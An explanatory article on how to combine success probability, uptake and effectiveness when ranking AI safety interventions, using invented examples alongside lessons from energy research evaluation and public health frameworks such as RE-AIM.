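# How to combine success probability, uptake and effectiveness when ranking AI safety interventions

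## What a ranking of AI safety interventions tries to estimate

An AI safety intervention is any work or measure meant to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. The term covers research on training models to behave as their makers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, technical standards, laws, and the safeguards companies build into their products. There aren't enough people or money to carry out every proposal, so somebody has to decide which come first.

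Ideally, a ranking orders interventions by how much each would lower the risk. Nobody knows that in advance, so the ranker has to estimate it. The estimate usually breaks into smaller ones, because an intervention can fail for unrelated reasons. A safeguard lowers no risk if no company installs it, however well it would work, or if it catches nothing, even when every company uses it.

### Who makes these rankings

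Philanthropic funders have to decide which proposals get money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million in 2025 and expects to give $350 million in 2026. Even with this growth, Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many good proposals to leave room for its most important bets, and its main constraint is staff time.

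A funder like this doesn't need a complete list. Proposals arrive at different times, and staff can judge each one against a bar, which is roughly the value of what else the same money and attention could achieve. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Such a decision still depends on a ranking, though most of that ranking is implicit in where the bar is set.

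Government research programmes can work from an actual list of proposals. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, reported more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund's backers put up £27 million in all, and the institute had to decide which set of projects to fund within that fixed budget. Individual grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

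A developer's safety team instead has to decide what the company's engineers should work on, and which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work. This work takes up engineers' time, and six weeks is a long delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

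Researchers also publish rankings for others to use. For example, *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks areas of AI reliability and security research by how promising experts find them.

None of these people can decide from the ranking alone. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, tells officials to rank their options by social value. Officials must also weigh the uncertainties, the effect on the public finances, who gains and who loses, and whatever they could not express in money.

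### The ideas behind the estimate

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that measures how likely something is. If a research project has a success probability of 0.2, then about 20 in every 100 projects like it should succeed. For most AI safety work no such set of 100 exists, so the number is somebody's degree of belief.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. For example, the Alignment Project received roughly 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of those. An application's chance of funding was about 7.5% overall, and about 59% given that it had been shortlisted. Multiplying the chance of being shortlisted, about 12.6%, by that 59% gives the overall 7.5%.

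An expected value is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The method in the *Green Book* is to list the values that a cost or benefit might take, multiply each by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a monitoring project has a 0.1 chance of preventing 50 incidents a year and a 0.9 chance of preventing none. Its expected value is 5 incidents prevented a year, even though the project will prevent either 50 or none. The arithmetic is easy, but the UK government warns its officials that finding the probabilities is often difficult and subjective.

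A counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a funder pays for a testing tool that a company would otherwise have built itself six months later. The funder can take credit only for the six months of earlier testing. The *Green Book* calls outcomes that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and outcomes that happen because of the intervention "additionality". It also notes that under business as usual, people keep pursuing their aims with their existing budgets.

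The comparison gets harder as the intervention gets bigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, partly because other companies could adopt the safety methods it publishes. He also concedes that a company at the front of the field speeds the field up. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so scoring that claim requires estimating both effects.

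Baseline risk is the chance of harm in the counterfactual world. An estimate of it needs to state the harm and the period, and leaving either out causes much confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from late 2025. For the risk from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, the average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

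Those numbers are much higher than the roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century that forecasters gave in an earlier tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, but the two estimates cover different events. The Delphi study counts more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, as a catastrophe. Scores based on one of these baselines therefore can't be ranked against scores based on the other. Saeri and colleagues add that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

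Such a figure is also probably too high to use as the baseline for a single new project. Business as usual in the Delphi study assumes that organisations and governments add no further AI-specific mitigations. That is more pessimistic than the *Green Book*'s version of business as usual, and probably more pessimistic than reality, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to nearly triple its spending in a year. The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic mitigations, in which only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. A funder weighing one more grant is presumably somewhere between the two scenarios, so using the higher figure would make every intervention look better than it is.

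### From work to reduced risk

Several things must happen for a grant to reduce AI risk. First, the funded work must produce a usable result, such as a training method, a test or a draft law. Then someone with power over AI systems must adopt the result. Finally, the result must remove some of the risk where it is adopted.

Government economists call this kind of account a theory of change, and the *Green Book* divides it into inputs, outputs and outcomes. For a railway, the workers and steel are inputs, the line is the output, and better transport connections are the outcome. There is more reason to doubt the step from output to outcome in AI safety than for a railway, because the people who produce a safety method are often not the people who train and run the models.

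Others who have studied the value of research split the chain at the same places. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a cost-effectiveness model in 2023 whose research module covers global health and animal welfare. In that module, a project can fail because the researchers find no improvement or because nobody adopts the one they find. Rethink Priorities also commissioned a review of neglected AI projects, in which Michael Dickens writes that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and AI companies act on them. He also thinks that funders neglect the work of getting ideas adopted, but his first claim doesn't depend on that judgement.

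The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria for Alignment Project proposals, which reflect the same links. Two of them, whether the proposal is feasible and whether the team is likely to deliver, bear on success. A third, whether the proposal is actionable, bears on adoption. It includes how the findings would reach potential users and how the research fits the needs of industry or regulators. The other two are relevance and innovation. None of the five requires an estimate of how much risk the finished result would remove, so the last link gets the least explicit attention.

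Putting a number on each link gives the basic formula:

*reduction in risk = baseline risk × success probability × uptake × effectiveness*

Success probability is the chance that the work produces a usable result in time to matter. Uptake is the share of the relevant risk that comes from actors who adopt the result, given that the work succeeds. Effectiveness is the fraction of the risk from those actors that the result removes, given how they would use it in practice. Each number is conditional on the earlier ones, just as the 59% for the Alignment Project was conditional on the shortlist, so the formula multiplies them. Some rankings add component scores instead, which can produce a different order.

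The formula gives an expected value, but a slightly optimistic one, because it assumes that failed work leaves the risk unchanged. A safety project can also increase the risk, and Rethink Priorities' model by default gives efforts to reduce AI risk a nontrivial chance of doing so. The formula also leaves out the cost of the work, which matters when dividing a budget.

### Four invented interventions

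The four interventions below and all their numbers are hypothetical. All four target the same risk, so they share a baseline.

| Intervention | Success probability | Uptake | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a new training method | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| B: an evaluation standard | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| C: a formal safety guarantee | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| D: an incident-reporting routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

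Intervention A is research on a training method that would make models less likely to pursue goals their developers did not intend. It will probably fail, but most developers would use it if it worked. B is a shared procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities before release. C is a mathematical proof that a system will stay within specified limits. It would remove nearly all of the risk wherever a developer used it, but the proof is very hard to produce and few developers would accept the restrictions it places on their systems. D is a routine for companies to log and share failures and near misses. It is popular and easy to set up, but it reduces risk only slightly.

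For intervention A, the chance of success times the uptake is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Multiplying by the effectiveness gives 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048, so A removes, in expectation, 4.8% of the baseline risk. If the baseline risk is 10% (a round number for the example, not a forecast), it falls by 0.48 percentage points to 9.52%. The 4.8% is a share of the risk, while the 0.48 percentage points is a change in the chance of the catastrophe, and a reader who confuses them in this example will be wrong by a factor of ten.

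The 9.52% risk is the probability-weighted average of two possible outcomes and equals neither of them, just as the monitoring project could not prevent exactly 5 incidents. With probability 0.8, the research fails and the risk stays at 10%. With probability 0.2, it succeeds and developers responsible for 80% of the risk adopt it. Their part of the risk falls by 30%, which reduces the total by 24%, to 7.6%.

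These inputs are almost certainly too high. When Rethink Priorities set its model's defaults, its researchers thought it implausible that any single project, even a billion-dollar one, would remove a significant portion of the risk from a given threat. Realistic scores would have more zeros after the decimal point.

The order of the interventions depends on which column of the table is used to sort them. The order by effectiveness is C, A, B, D. The order by success probability is the exact reverse, D, B, A, C. The order by uptake is D, A, B, C.

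## Defining success, uptake and effectiveness so that they fit together

Two people can agree about everything that will happen to intervention B, the evaluation standard, and still score it differently. One counts the standard as a success when somebody publishes it, and the other only when developers are using it. If both then multiply by the same uptake, at least one score is wrong.

### Writing each component as a question

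Evaluators can avoid this by writing each component as a question that somebody could settle after the fact. The US National Research Council addressed the same problem in *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005), which describes a method for judging the Department of Energy's research before anyone knows the results. The Council told reviewers to define a programme's goal and completion date so that they could later determine unambiguously whether the programme had met them.

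Success is hard to define precisely, even with a numerical target. The Department of Energy set a cost target of $28 per kilowatt for a hybrid-car battery by 2010. As the National Research Council's *Methodology for Prospective Evaluation of Department of Energy Programs* points out, that could mean that a customer can buy a battery at that price, or only that a firm could make one in principle. The price could also apply to the first battery produced or to the 500,000th.

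For intervention A, the new training method, the questions might look like this (the dates and thresholds are as hypothetical as the scores):

| Component | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Success | By the end of 2028, will the project have published a method that at least halves the rate of unintended goals on an agreed test, for at most 5% extra training cost? | Probability |
| Uptake | If so, what share of the baseline risk for 2030–2034 will come from developers who use the method on their most capable models by the end of 2029? | Share of total risk |
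| Effectiveness | If those developers use the method as they really would, what fraction of the risk from their models will it remove over 2030–2034? | Fraction of those developers' risk |

Each question assumes a favourable answer to the previous one. The energy reviewers likewise judged a technology's chance in the market assuming that the research had met its technical goals. Without the "if so", a forecaster might reasonably put A's uptake at 0.16, because the method will probably never exist. Multiplying 0.16 by the success probability of 0.2 would count the same possible failure twice and give A a fifth of its proper score.

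Uptake should also be measured as a share of risk rather than a share of developers. Suppose nine of ten developers adopt a safeguard, but the tenth is responsible for 40% of the risk. Uptake is then 0.6, although counting developers would give 0.9. Developers who care little about safety are probably both riskier and slower to adopt safeguards, so counting developers will usually make an intervention look better than it is.

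An uptake of 0.5 could also mean either that developers who account for half of the risk are certain to adopt, or that there is a 50% chance that everybody adopts and a 50% chance that nobody does. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) makes this distinction by separating the probability that anyone deploys a technology from the rate at which it then spreads. Both meanings of 0.5 give the same expected value, so the basic formula needs only a single uptake figure, but the ranker should know which meaning it has.

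Finally, the choice of threshold for success changes all three numbers. If A's method only had to cut the rate of unintended goals by a tenth, success would be more likely, but developers would have less reason to adopt the method and it would remove less risk. If the threshold is very high, useful partial results count for nothing. The National Research Council warned that official targets are often "stretch goals", and that judging a programme by those alone tends to underestimate its benefits. Its solution was to define several levels of success, each with its own probability and consequences.

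### Errors that change the ranking

With the components as defined above, B scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.036. D, the incident-reporting routine, scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.0243, so B ranks above D.

Now suppose a reviewer defines B's success as "published and in use". If the uptake of 0.5 means an even chance that developers adopt the standard, the reviewer's success probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Uptake should then be 1, because the 0.3 already includes adoption. If a colleague enters the original 0.5 for uptake instead, B's score drops to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.018, which is half what it should be, and B falls below D even though nobody has made a bad forecast.

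The energy reviewers nearly made this mistake. The Department of Energy considered the goals of its coal gasification programme met only once power companies had deployed the technology commercially. The National Research Council panel on that programme noted that this caused confusion about when the benefits would arrive. The department's target date of 2010 was for finishing the research, and the panel expected a plant with the promised improvements to be ready for the grid only around 2024. The panel then defined technical success by a plant's cost and efficiency and estimated separately how many plants companies would build.

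Another common error is to put a laboratory result in the effectiveness column. Public health researchers call the effect of a treatment under ideal conditions its efficacy, and the effect in ordinary use its effectiveness. The gap can be large. According to *The modest impact of most popular interventions*, a book chapter on ways to stop smoking, researchers often note that many smokers use nicotine replacement and other cessation drugs incorrectly or for too short a time. The chapter adds that professional support can improve quit rates, though few smokers seem to want it.

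Suppose that B's tests would remove 40% of a developer's risk if the developer ran all of them and acted on every bad result. In practice, developers run the full procedure on models that account for half of their risk, and act on 60% of the bad results. B's effectiveness is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, the figure in the original table. Using 0.4 instead would raise B's score to 0.12, two and a half times A's 0.048, and put B first. This error is most damaging when only some of the interventions have laboratory results, because they are then compared with interventions scored on realistic field estimates.

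### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The scores so far don't account for the counterfactual. Correcting this means answering all the questions twice, once assuming the funding is given and once assuming it isn't.

D is the likeliest of the four to happen anyway, because it is cheap and popular. Suppose that without the grant there is still a 0.85 chance that an industry group writes a similar routine, that its uptake would be 0.8, and that it would work equally well where companies used it:

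*with the grant: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.0243*

*without the grant: 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.0204*

*difference: 0.0039*

The grant deserves credit for removing 0.39% of the risk, about a sixth of the original score. C, the formal safety guarantee, scores only 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.00475, or 0.475%, but if nobody else would attempt the proof, C keeps its full score and moves ahead of D.

It is tempting to subtract within each column first and then multiply the differences, but this gives nonsense. D's effectiveness is the same in both worlds, so that difference is zero and the whole product would be zero, even though the grant plainly does some good. The correct way to see where the gain comes from is to change one link at a time:

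*more likely success: (0.9 − 0.85) × 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.0012*

*wider uptake: 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.8) × 0.03 = 0.0027*

*better effectiveness: 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.03 − 0.03) = 0*

These add up to 0.0039 again. Changing uptake before success would divide the gain slightly differently but not change the total. Most of the grant's value comes from persuading more companies to use the routine, so the funder might do better to pay for that and let the industry group do the writing.

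Both products need to be shares of the same risk, which is the risk if nobody produced a reporting routine. A baseline forecast that already includes the industry group's routine is slightly lower. The two baselines differ by only about 2% for a measure as weak as D, but the difference would matter for a powerful measure that others are likely to produce.

Sometimes others would be just as likely to do the work without the funding, but would do it later. For 22 chemical industry projects, the Department of Energy assumed that companies would eventually develop each technology themselves, and that government money would usually bring it forward by 3 to 5 years. The National Research Council panel on those projects accepted this assumption and counted only the benefit of having the technologies sooner. That benefit already excluded what the companies would achieve on their own, so the panel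 gave the branch without funding a value of zero to avoid subtracting the companies' work twice.

The same reasoning applies to A. If another team would produce an equivalent method two years later, and the risk is spread evenly over five years, A's funder can claim two-fifths of 0.048, or about 0.019. A then ranks below B, provided nobody else would have written B's standard.

These corrected scores are less reliable than the uncorrected ones. The National Research Council found the subtraction especially hard where a government programme was small compared with private work on the same goal, because the result was a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. D has this problem. If the estimate for the world without the grant is 10% too low or too high, the grant's contribution could be from about 0.0019 to 0.0059, a threefold range. The uncorrected score looks more stable,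 but it doesn't measure how much the grant contributes.

### Energy research: technical risk and market risk

The National Research Council developed its method because Congress wanted to know which of the Department of Energy's programmes to continue, expand or cut. In the 2007 report, six panels of outside experts each examined one programme. The department's benefit estimates assumed that every programme would meet its technical goals, but several panels thought the programme they examined had a very small chance of doing so on schedule.

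Each panel drew a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice or uncertain event. The tree branches first on whether the government funds the programme, then on the technical outcomes, and then on the factors that affect the market's response to the technology, such as rival products and other inventions it depends on. The panel assigned a probability to each uncertain outcome and a benefit to the end of each path, then calculated the probability-weighted average benefit with and without funding. The programme's value is the average with funding minus the average without it.

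The coal panel studied plants that turn coal into gas, burn the gas in a turbine and use the waste heat to generate more electricity. It defined four levels of technical success and estimated the chance of reaching each one:

| Efficiency and capital cost of the plant | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| About 39%, $1,400 per kilowatt (roughly the technology of the time) | 5% | 50% |
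| 42%, $1,265 per kilowatt | 45% | 40% |
| 45%, $1,135 per kilowatt | 40% | 10% |
| 48%, $1,040 per kilowatt (roughly the department's goal) | 10% | 0% |

The panel then estimated uptake for each level by comparing the cost of electricity from these plants with that from their competitors. At the lowest level, companies would build none of the plants, and the economic benefit would be zero. At the highest level, the benefit would be $30 billion to $33 billion. The average was $8.6 billion with the programme and $2.2 billion without it, so the panel valued the programme at $6.4 billion. Crediting the programme with the full $8.6 billion would have overstated its value by about a third.

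That result assumed official price forecasts, and that the new plants would replace conventional coal plants. If they replaced natural gas plants instead, the value rose to $7.8 billion. The type of plant replaced mattered far more when oil and gas prices were high. The programme was then worth $7 billion if the new plants replaced coal and $47 billion if they replaced gas. An AI safety funder should expect a similar problem, because a new safeguard's value depends on what developers would otherwise have used.

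The panel declined to give any figure for a future with a tax on carbon emissions, because the plants would then be valuable mainly if separate research on storing carbon also succeeded, and it saw no way to divide the credit between the two. Some AI safety work probably has the same problem, such as a monitoring tool that is useful only with a better way of reading a model's internal states.

The panel had warned that these plants could not compete if natural gas cost less than about $5 per million British thermal units (a measure of energy). American gas stayed below that price for nearly all of the 2010s, and power companies built very few of the plants. This shows why it was worth estimating uptake separately from technical success, though it doesn't make the panel's probabilities wrong. The National Academies' *Methodology for Estimating Prospective Benefits of Energy Efficiency and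 Fossil Energy R&D* (2004) had already noted that a programme can meet all its goals and still be worthless if a rival technology meets the same need sooner, better or more cheaply.

### Public health: reach times efficacy

Public health researchers usually start with a treatment that already exists, so they don't include a success probability. In 1996, Abrams and colleagues defined an intervention's impact as its reach (the percentage of the population that receives it) times its efficacy, according to *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives*, a summary from the NCCMT, a Canadian centre for public health methods.

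In a 1990 South Australian study described in the book chapter on smoking, 24% of smokers most preferred a programme through their doctor. Only 7% were potentially interested in a stop-smoking group, and 0.6% in a telephone quitline. If interest is a rough guide to reach, a quitline would have to be 40 times as effective per user as the doctor's programme to have the same impact, which no plausible improvement in the advice could achieve. The figures are old, and people who express interest in a survey may not turn up, but a researcher who looked only at quit rates among users would miss the difference in reach.

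*Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) extended this into the RE-AIM framework, which stands for reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance. Adoption is the share of settings, such as clinics, that offer the programme. Implementation is how fully they deliver it, and maintenance is whether the delivery and the benefit last. Later versions replaced "efficacy" with "effectiveness". This was a sensible change, since health decisions still relied heavily on efficacy data, as Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues complained in *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (2006). They also complained that no index summarised the combined impact of the dimensions.

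The natural way to summarise the dimensions is to multiply reach by effectiveness for the impact on individuals, and adoption by implementation for the impact across settings. Suppose the doctor's programme, with its reach of 24%, makes an extra 10% of participants quit. Its individual impact is then 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024. If half of doctors' practices offer the programme and they deliver 80% of it, its setting impact is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to what the practices leave out, multiplying the two impacts gives 0.0096, so the programme makes about one smoker in 100 quit. If 60% of those are still not smoking a year later, the lasting effect is about 0.6%.

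It is easy to double count even with a list this careful. The 24% is the share of smokers who want the programme, so it makes sense to multiply it by adoption. If it were the share of all smokers who actually attended, it would already reflect the practices that offer nothing, and multiplying by 0.5 would count them twice. Likewise, if the researchers measured the 10% in ordinary practices that skipped part of the programme, that figure already reflects imperfect implementation.

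For AI safety, reach and adoption belong in uptake, while implementation and maintenance belong in effectiveness. If a developer installs a safeguard and switches it off a year later, that is a maintenance problem, which a short trial would not detect. The main difference between reach and uptake is that reach counts every person equally, whereas uptake gives more weight to the developers responsible for more of the risk.

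### Alignment research: alignment and competitiveness

Alignment researchers have also separated how well a method works from whether it is practical to use. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which covers broad plans for training advanced systems, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He discussed each proposal against four criteria but did not combine them into a score.

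Two of the headings concern alignment. Outer alignment is whether a model that did perfectly on its training objective would do what people want. Inner alignment is whether training would produce a model that pursues that objective, rather than another goal that happened to give good results during training.

The other two concern competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team somewhat ahead of its rivals could use the training process without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. One of the eleven proposals was to train AI only on science and engineering problems and keep it from learning about people. Such a system might be safer, but it would make a poor manager or personal assistant, so somebody would probably build a different system for those jobs.

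Competitiveness affects uptake because a safety method can take developers time or money, or make their models less capable. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks, but few companies would accept a year. Worse performance also reduces uptake, which is why C's uptake is low.

But competitiveness is only one cause of uptake. Developers can adopt an uncompetitive method because a law requires it, or ignore a competitive one because they haven't heard of it. Since competitiveness already affects uptake, multiplying by both counts it twice. Hubinger's alignment criteria don't fit neatly into a single component either. Doubt about inner alignment lowers the success probability if success requires showing that the training works, but it lowers effectiveness if success only requires publishing a method.

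### A checklist for the components

The following tests apply to any list of components that somebody intends to multiply, including lists with different names or more links.

1. Set each component to zero in turn. The whole benefit should disappear every time. If some of it survives, the intervention has a second pathway, which needs a chain of its own.
2. Set every component to one. All of the baseline risk should disappear. If some would remain, for example because developers might install a safeguard and ignore its warnings, a link is missing.
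3. Think of a specific setback, such as a doubling of the method's training cost, and ask which components it lowers. If it lowers two for the same reason, as it would on a list with both competitiveness and uptake, they overlap.
4. Check that each question assumes good answers to all the earlier ones, and that no earlier question already requires a later step.
5. Ask whether two people who disagree today would have to agree once the date has passed. If not, the question probably lacks an actor, a date or a unit.
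6. Multiply the units. A probability, a share of the total risk and a fraction of that share give a fraction of the total risk. A share of companies does not.
7. Find out where each effectiveness figure comes from. If it comes from a laboratory, add a link for real use, and if it comes from the field, make sure that no other component makes the same deduction.
8. Answer every question again for the world without the funding, and subtract the two products once.

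## When to multiply the components and when to add them

Of the four hypothetical interventions, A, the new training method, ranks first if we multiply success probability, uptake and effectiveness, while D, the incident-reporting routine, ranks first if we average them. Both methods are common, but only the product estimates how much risk an intervention removes, and it still needs adjusting in some cases.

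### Necessary links multiply

The product comes from the chain rule of probability, which extends the shortlisting calculation for the Alignment Project to any number of steps. For three steps, the rule is:

*P(X and Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y)*

The rule also covers uptake and effectiveness, although they are shares of risk rather than probabilities. In 1,000 hypothetical futures where the catastrophe would happen without A, the research succeeds in 200 if A goes ahead. In 160 of those 200, the developer that would have caused the catastrophe uses the new method, and in 48 of those 160 the method prevents it. A therefore prevents 48 of the 1,000 catastrophes, which matches the 0.048 from the basic formula.

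The success probability should be the probability of success in these 1,000 futures. If a catastrophe is most likely when AI progresses quickly, researchers will also have the least time in these futures. A might succeed in 20% of all futures but only 15% of these, in which case 15% is the right number to use.

Multiplying the components doesn't require them to be independent, as long as each number is conditional on the earlier ones. A's uptake depends completely on its success, since nobody can use a method that doesn't exist, but 0.2 × 0.8 is still the right calculation because 0.8 is the uptake if A succeeds.

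Multiplying assumes that every link is necessary. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply in the same way to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, where an attacker has to get into a system and also run malicious code there. They leave out steps that merely help the attack, and steps that would fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers, because including either kind would make the product too small. For B, the evaluation standard, endorsement by an official standards body is a necessary link only if developers wouldn't use the standard without it. If they might, multiplying by a 50% chance of endorsement would wrongly cut B's score in half.

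Analysts can also divide a chain too finely. Murray and colleagues point out that experts find narrow steps easier to estimate, and that a detailed model shows where the bottlenecks are. However, each division specifies particular ways for a step to happen and leaves out others that an expert judging the whole step would have considered. Nine links with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to 0.13. That is correct if all nine are necessary, but if some of them have alternatives, the intervention will look much less promising than it is.

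### Separate pathways add

C, the formal safety guarantee, scores 0.00475. But the attempt to find a proof might also produce tools for checking software, which developers could use whether or not anyone finishes the proof. If the chance of useful tools is 0.4, their uptake is 0.5 and their effectiveness is 0.02, this second pathway adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.004. That would bring C's score to 0.00875, with nearly half of it coming from the tools.

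Adding pathways is an approximation. Suppose an attacker can get into a system by deceiving an employee, with a 0.3 chance of success, or by exploiting a software flaw, with a 0.2 chance. If the two are independent, the rule that Murray and colleagues use gives the chance that at least one works:

*1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44*

Adding gives 0.5, because it counts twice the cases in which both work. For C's two pathways the difference is about 0.00002, so adding is fine. But for two pathways that each remove 60% of the risk, adding gives an impossible 120%, while the exact rule gives 84%. Single projects rarely have effects that large, so the correction matters mainly for a developer that combines several strong safeguards.

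### Harmful pathways subtract

Some pathways increase the risk, and their products need a minus sign. The general formula is a sum of products:

*reduction in risk = baseline risk × (products for helpful pathways − products for harmful pathways)*

One much-discussed way safety research can do harm is by making AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". For example, training a model on people's preferences to make it behave better also tends to make it smarter, because people prefer smarter models. The paper doesn't treat this as bad in itself, since a smarter model can also avoid some accidents. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* makes the stronger claim that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model,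 which helps developers understand what they are building and so build faster.

A could easily have this problem. Models trained with the new method might be more reliable and sell better, and the extra money could bring dangerous models closer. Suppose that this adds back 6% of the risk from the developers who use the method:

*0.2 × 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.06) = 0.0384*

A still scores just above B's 0.036. If the harm exceeded 7.5% of those developers' risk, or a quarter of the benefit, A would rank below B.

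Alignment researchers disagree about whether the harm is that large. A rough estimate for the whole field multiplies the share of AI researchers who work on safety, how much each one speeds up capabilities compared with somebody who is trying to, and how many months of safety progress it would take to make up for one month of faster AI progress. With values of 1% to 10%, 10% and 10, the harm is 1% to 10% of the benefit, and A would stay in first place. The second number is the most disputed. If it is 100%, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit, and A could lose its lead. A probably speeds up capabilities more than average, because a method that most developers want to use is likely to improve their products.

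Exponential growth does not make small speed-ups compound. If capabilities double every year, a one-off gain of 5% brings every later milestone forward by about 26 days, whenever the gain occurs. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that a little extra progress early on can have large consequences, because progress looks exponential for much of its course, but critics correctly replied that exponential growth doesn't have this effect.

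The answer changes if progress is faster than exponential, for example because AI systems do a growing share of the research. In the simplest such model, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities, so a 5% gain in capabilities shortens the remaining time by about 5%. That is nearly six months if the dangerous milestone is ten years away, but only 17 days if it is one year away. A ranker who wants to penalize A for speeding up AI therefore has to choose a growth model first.

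*X-Risk Analysis* recommends that researchers measure both effects. Image-recognition models that are more accurate also tend to be better at noticing unusual inputs, so a researcher who reports only the better detection may be taking credit for general progress. The paper suggests improving the ratio of safety to capabilities. That ratio is a sensible test for a single method, but a ranking still needs the subtraction. With the 6% harm, A's benefit is five times its harm, and its net gain is 0.0384. A minor project with a benefit of 0.002 and a harm of 0.0001 has a ratio of 20, but its net gain is only 0.0019.

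### What happens when somebody averages the components

Many scoring systems use a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a chosen weight and adds the results. With equal weights, this is the ordinary average. Leaving aside the extra pathways, the four interventions score as follows:

| Intervention | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new training method | 0.048 | 0.43 |
| B: an evaluation standard | 0.036 | 0.41 |
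| C: a formal safety guarantee | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| D: an incident-reporting routine | 0.024 | 0.61 |

The order by product is A, B, D, C, and the order by average is D, A, B, C. D comes first by average because its scores of 0.9 for success probability and uptake contribute 0.60 of its 0.61 average. If D did nothing to reduce risk, its average would be 0.60 and it would still be first.

C looks nearly as good as B for a similar reason. B removes more than seven times as much risk, but when the components are added, C's effectiveness of 0.95 makes up for its tiny chances of success and adoption. Decision analysts call this compensation. It doesn't make sense here, because even a very effective proof does no good unless it exists and somebody uses it.

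No weighted sum gives the same order as the product, which puts B above D and D above C. A weighted sum puts B above D only if the weight on effectiveness is more than three times the combined weight of the other two components, but it puts D above C only if the weight on effectiveness is less than their combined weight.

The average is also a poor guide to improving an intervention. Raising C's effectiveness from 0.95 to 1 increases the expected reduction in risk by about 5%, while raising its success probability from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles that reduction. Both changes increase the average equally, because each adds 0.05 to one component.

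### Geometric means, logarithms and weights

A weighted geometric mean reduces how much a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. It raises each component to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, with weights that sum to 1. A charity researcher who recommends this method gives the example of a foundation choosing where to treat a fictional disease. The foundation scores each country from 0 to 10 on how common the disease is (weight 30%), the lack of diagnostic tools (25%), how easy it is to start a charity there (20%) and the absence of similar charities (25%).

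| Country | Scores | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases of the disease | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Many cases | 9, 6, 5, 6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

If the foundation used the weighted average, it would go to a country where nobody has the disease. The geometric mean avoids this, because a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero.

The geometric mean with equal weights is the cube root of the product. The scores are 0.36 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.29 for D and 0.17 for C. The product gives the same order, because a larger number has a larger cube root, but the geometric means are not shares of risk. A removes ten times as much risk as C, yet its geometric mean is only about twice as high. A funder who compared these means with the projects' costs would greatly overrate C's value for money.

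Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the weighted geometric mean is:

*w₁ log(success) + w₂ log(uptake) + w₃ log(effectiveness)*

Adding scores is fine if they are logarithms. In base 10, the logarithms of A's components are −0.70, −0.10 and −0.52, which add up to −1.32, the logarithm of 0.048. Whether a rating from 1 to 5 behaves more like a probability or like a logarithm depends on how the rater uses the scale.

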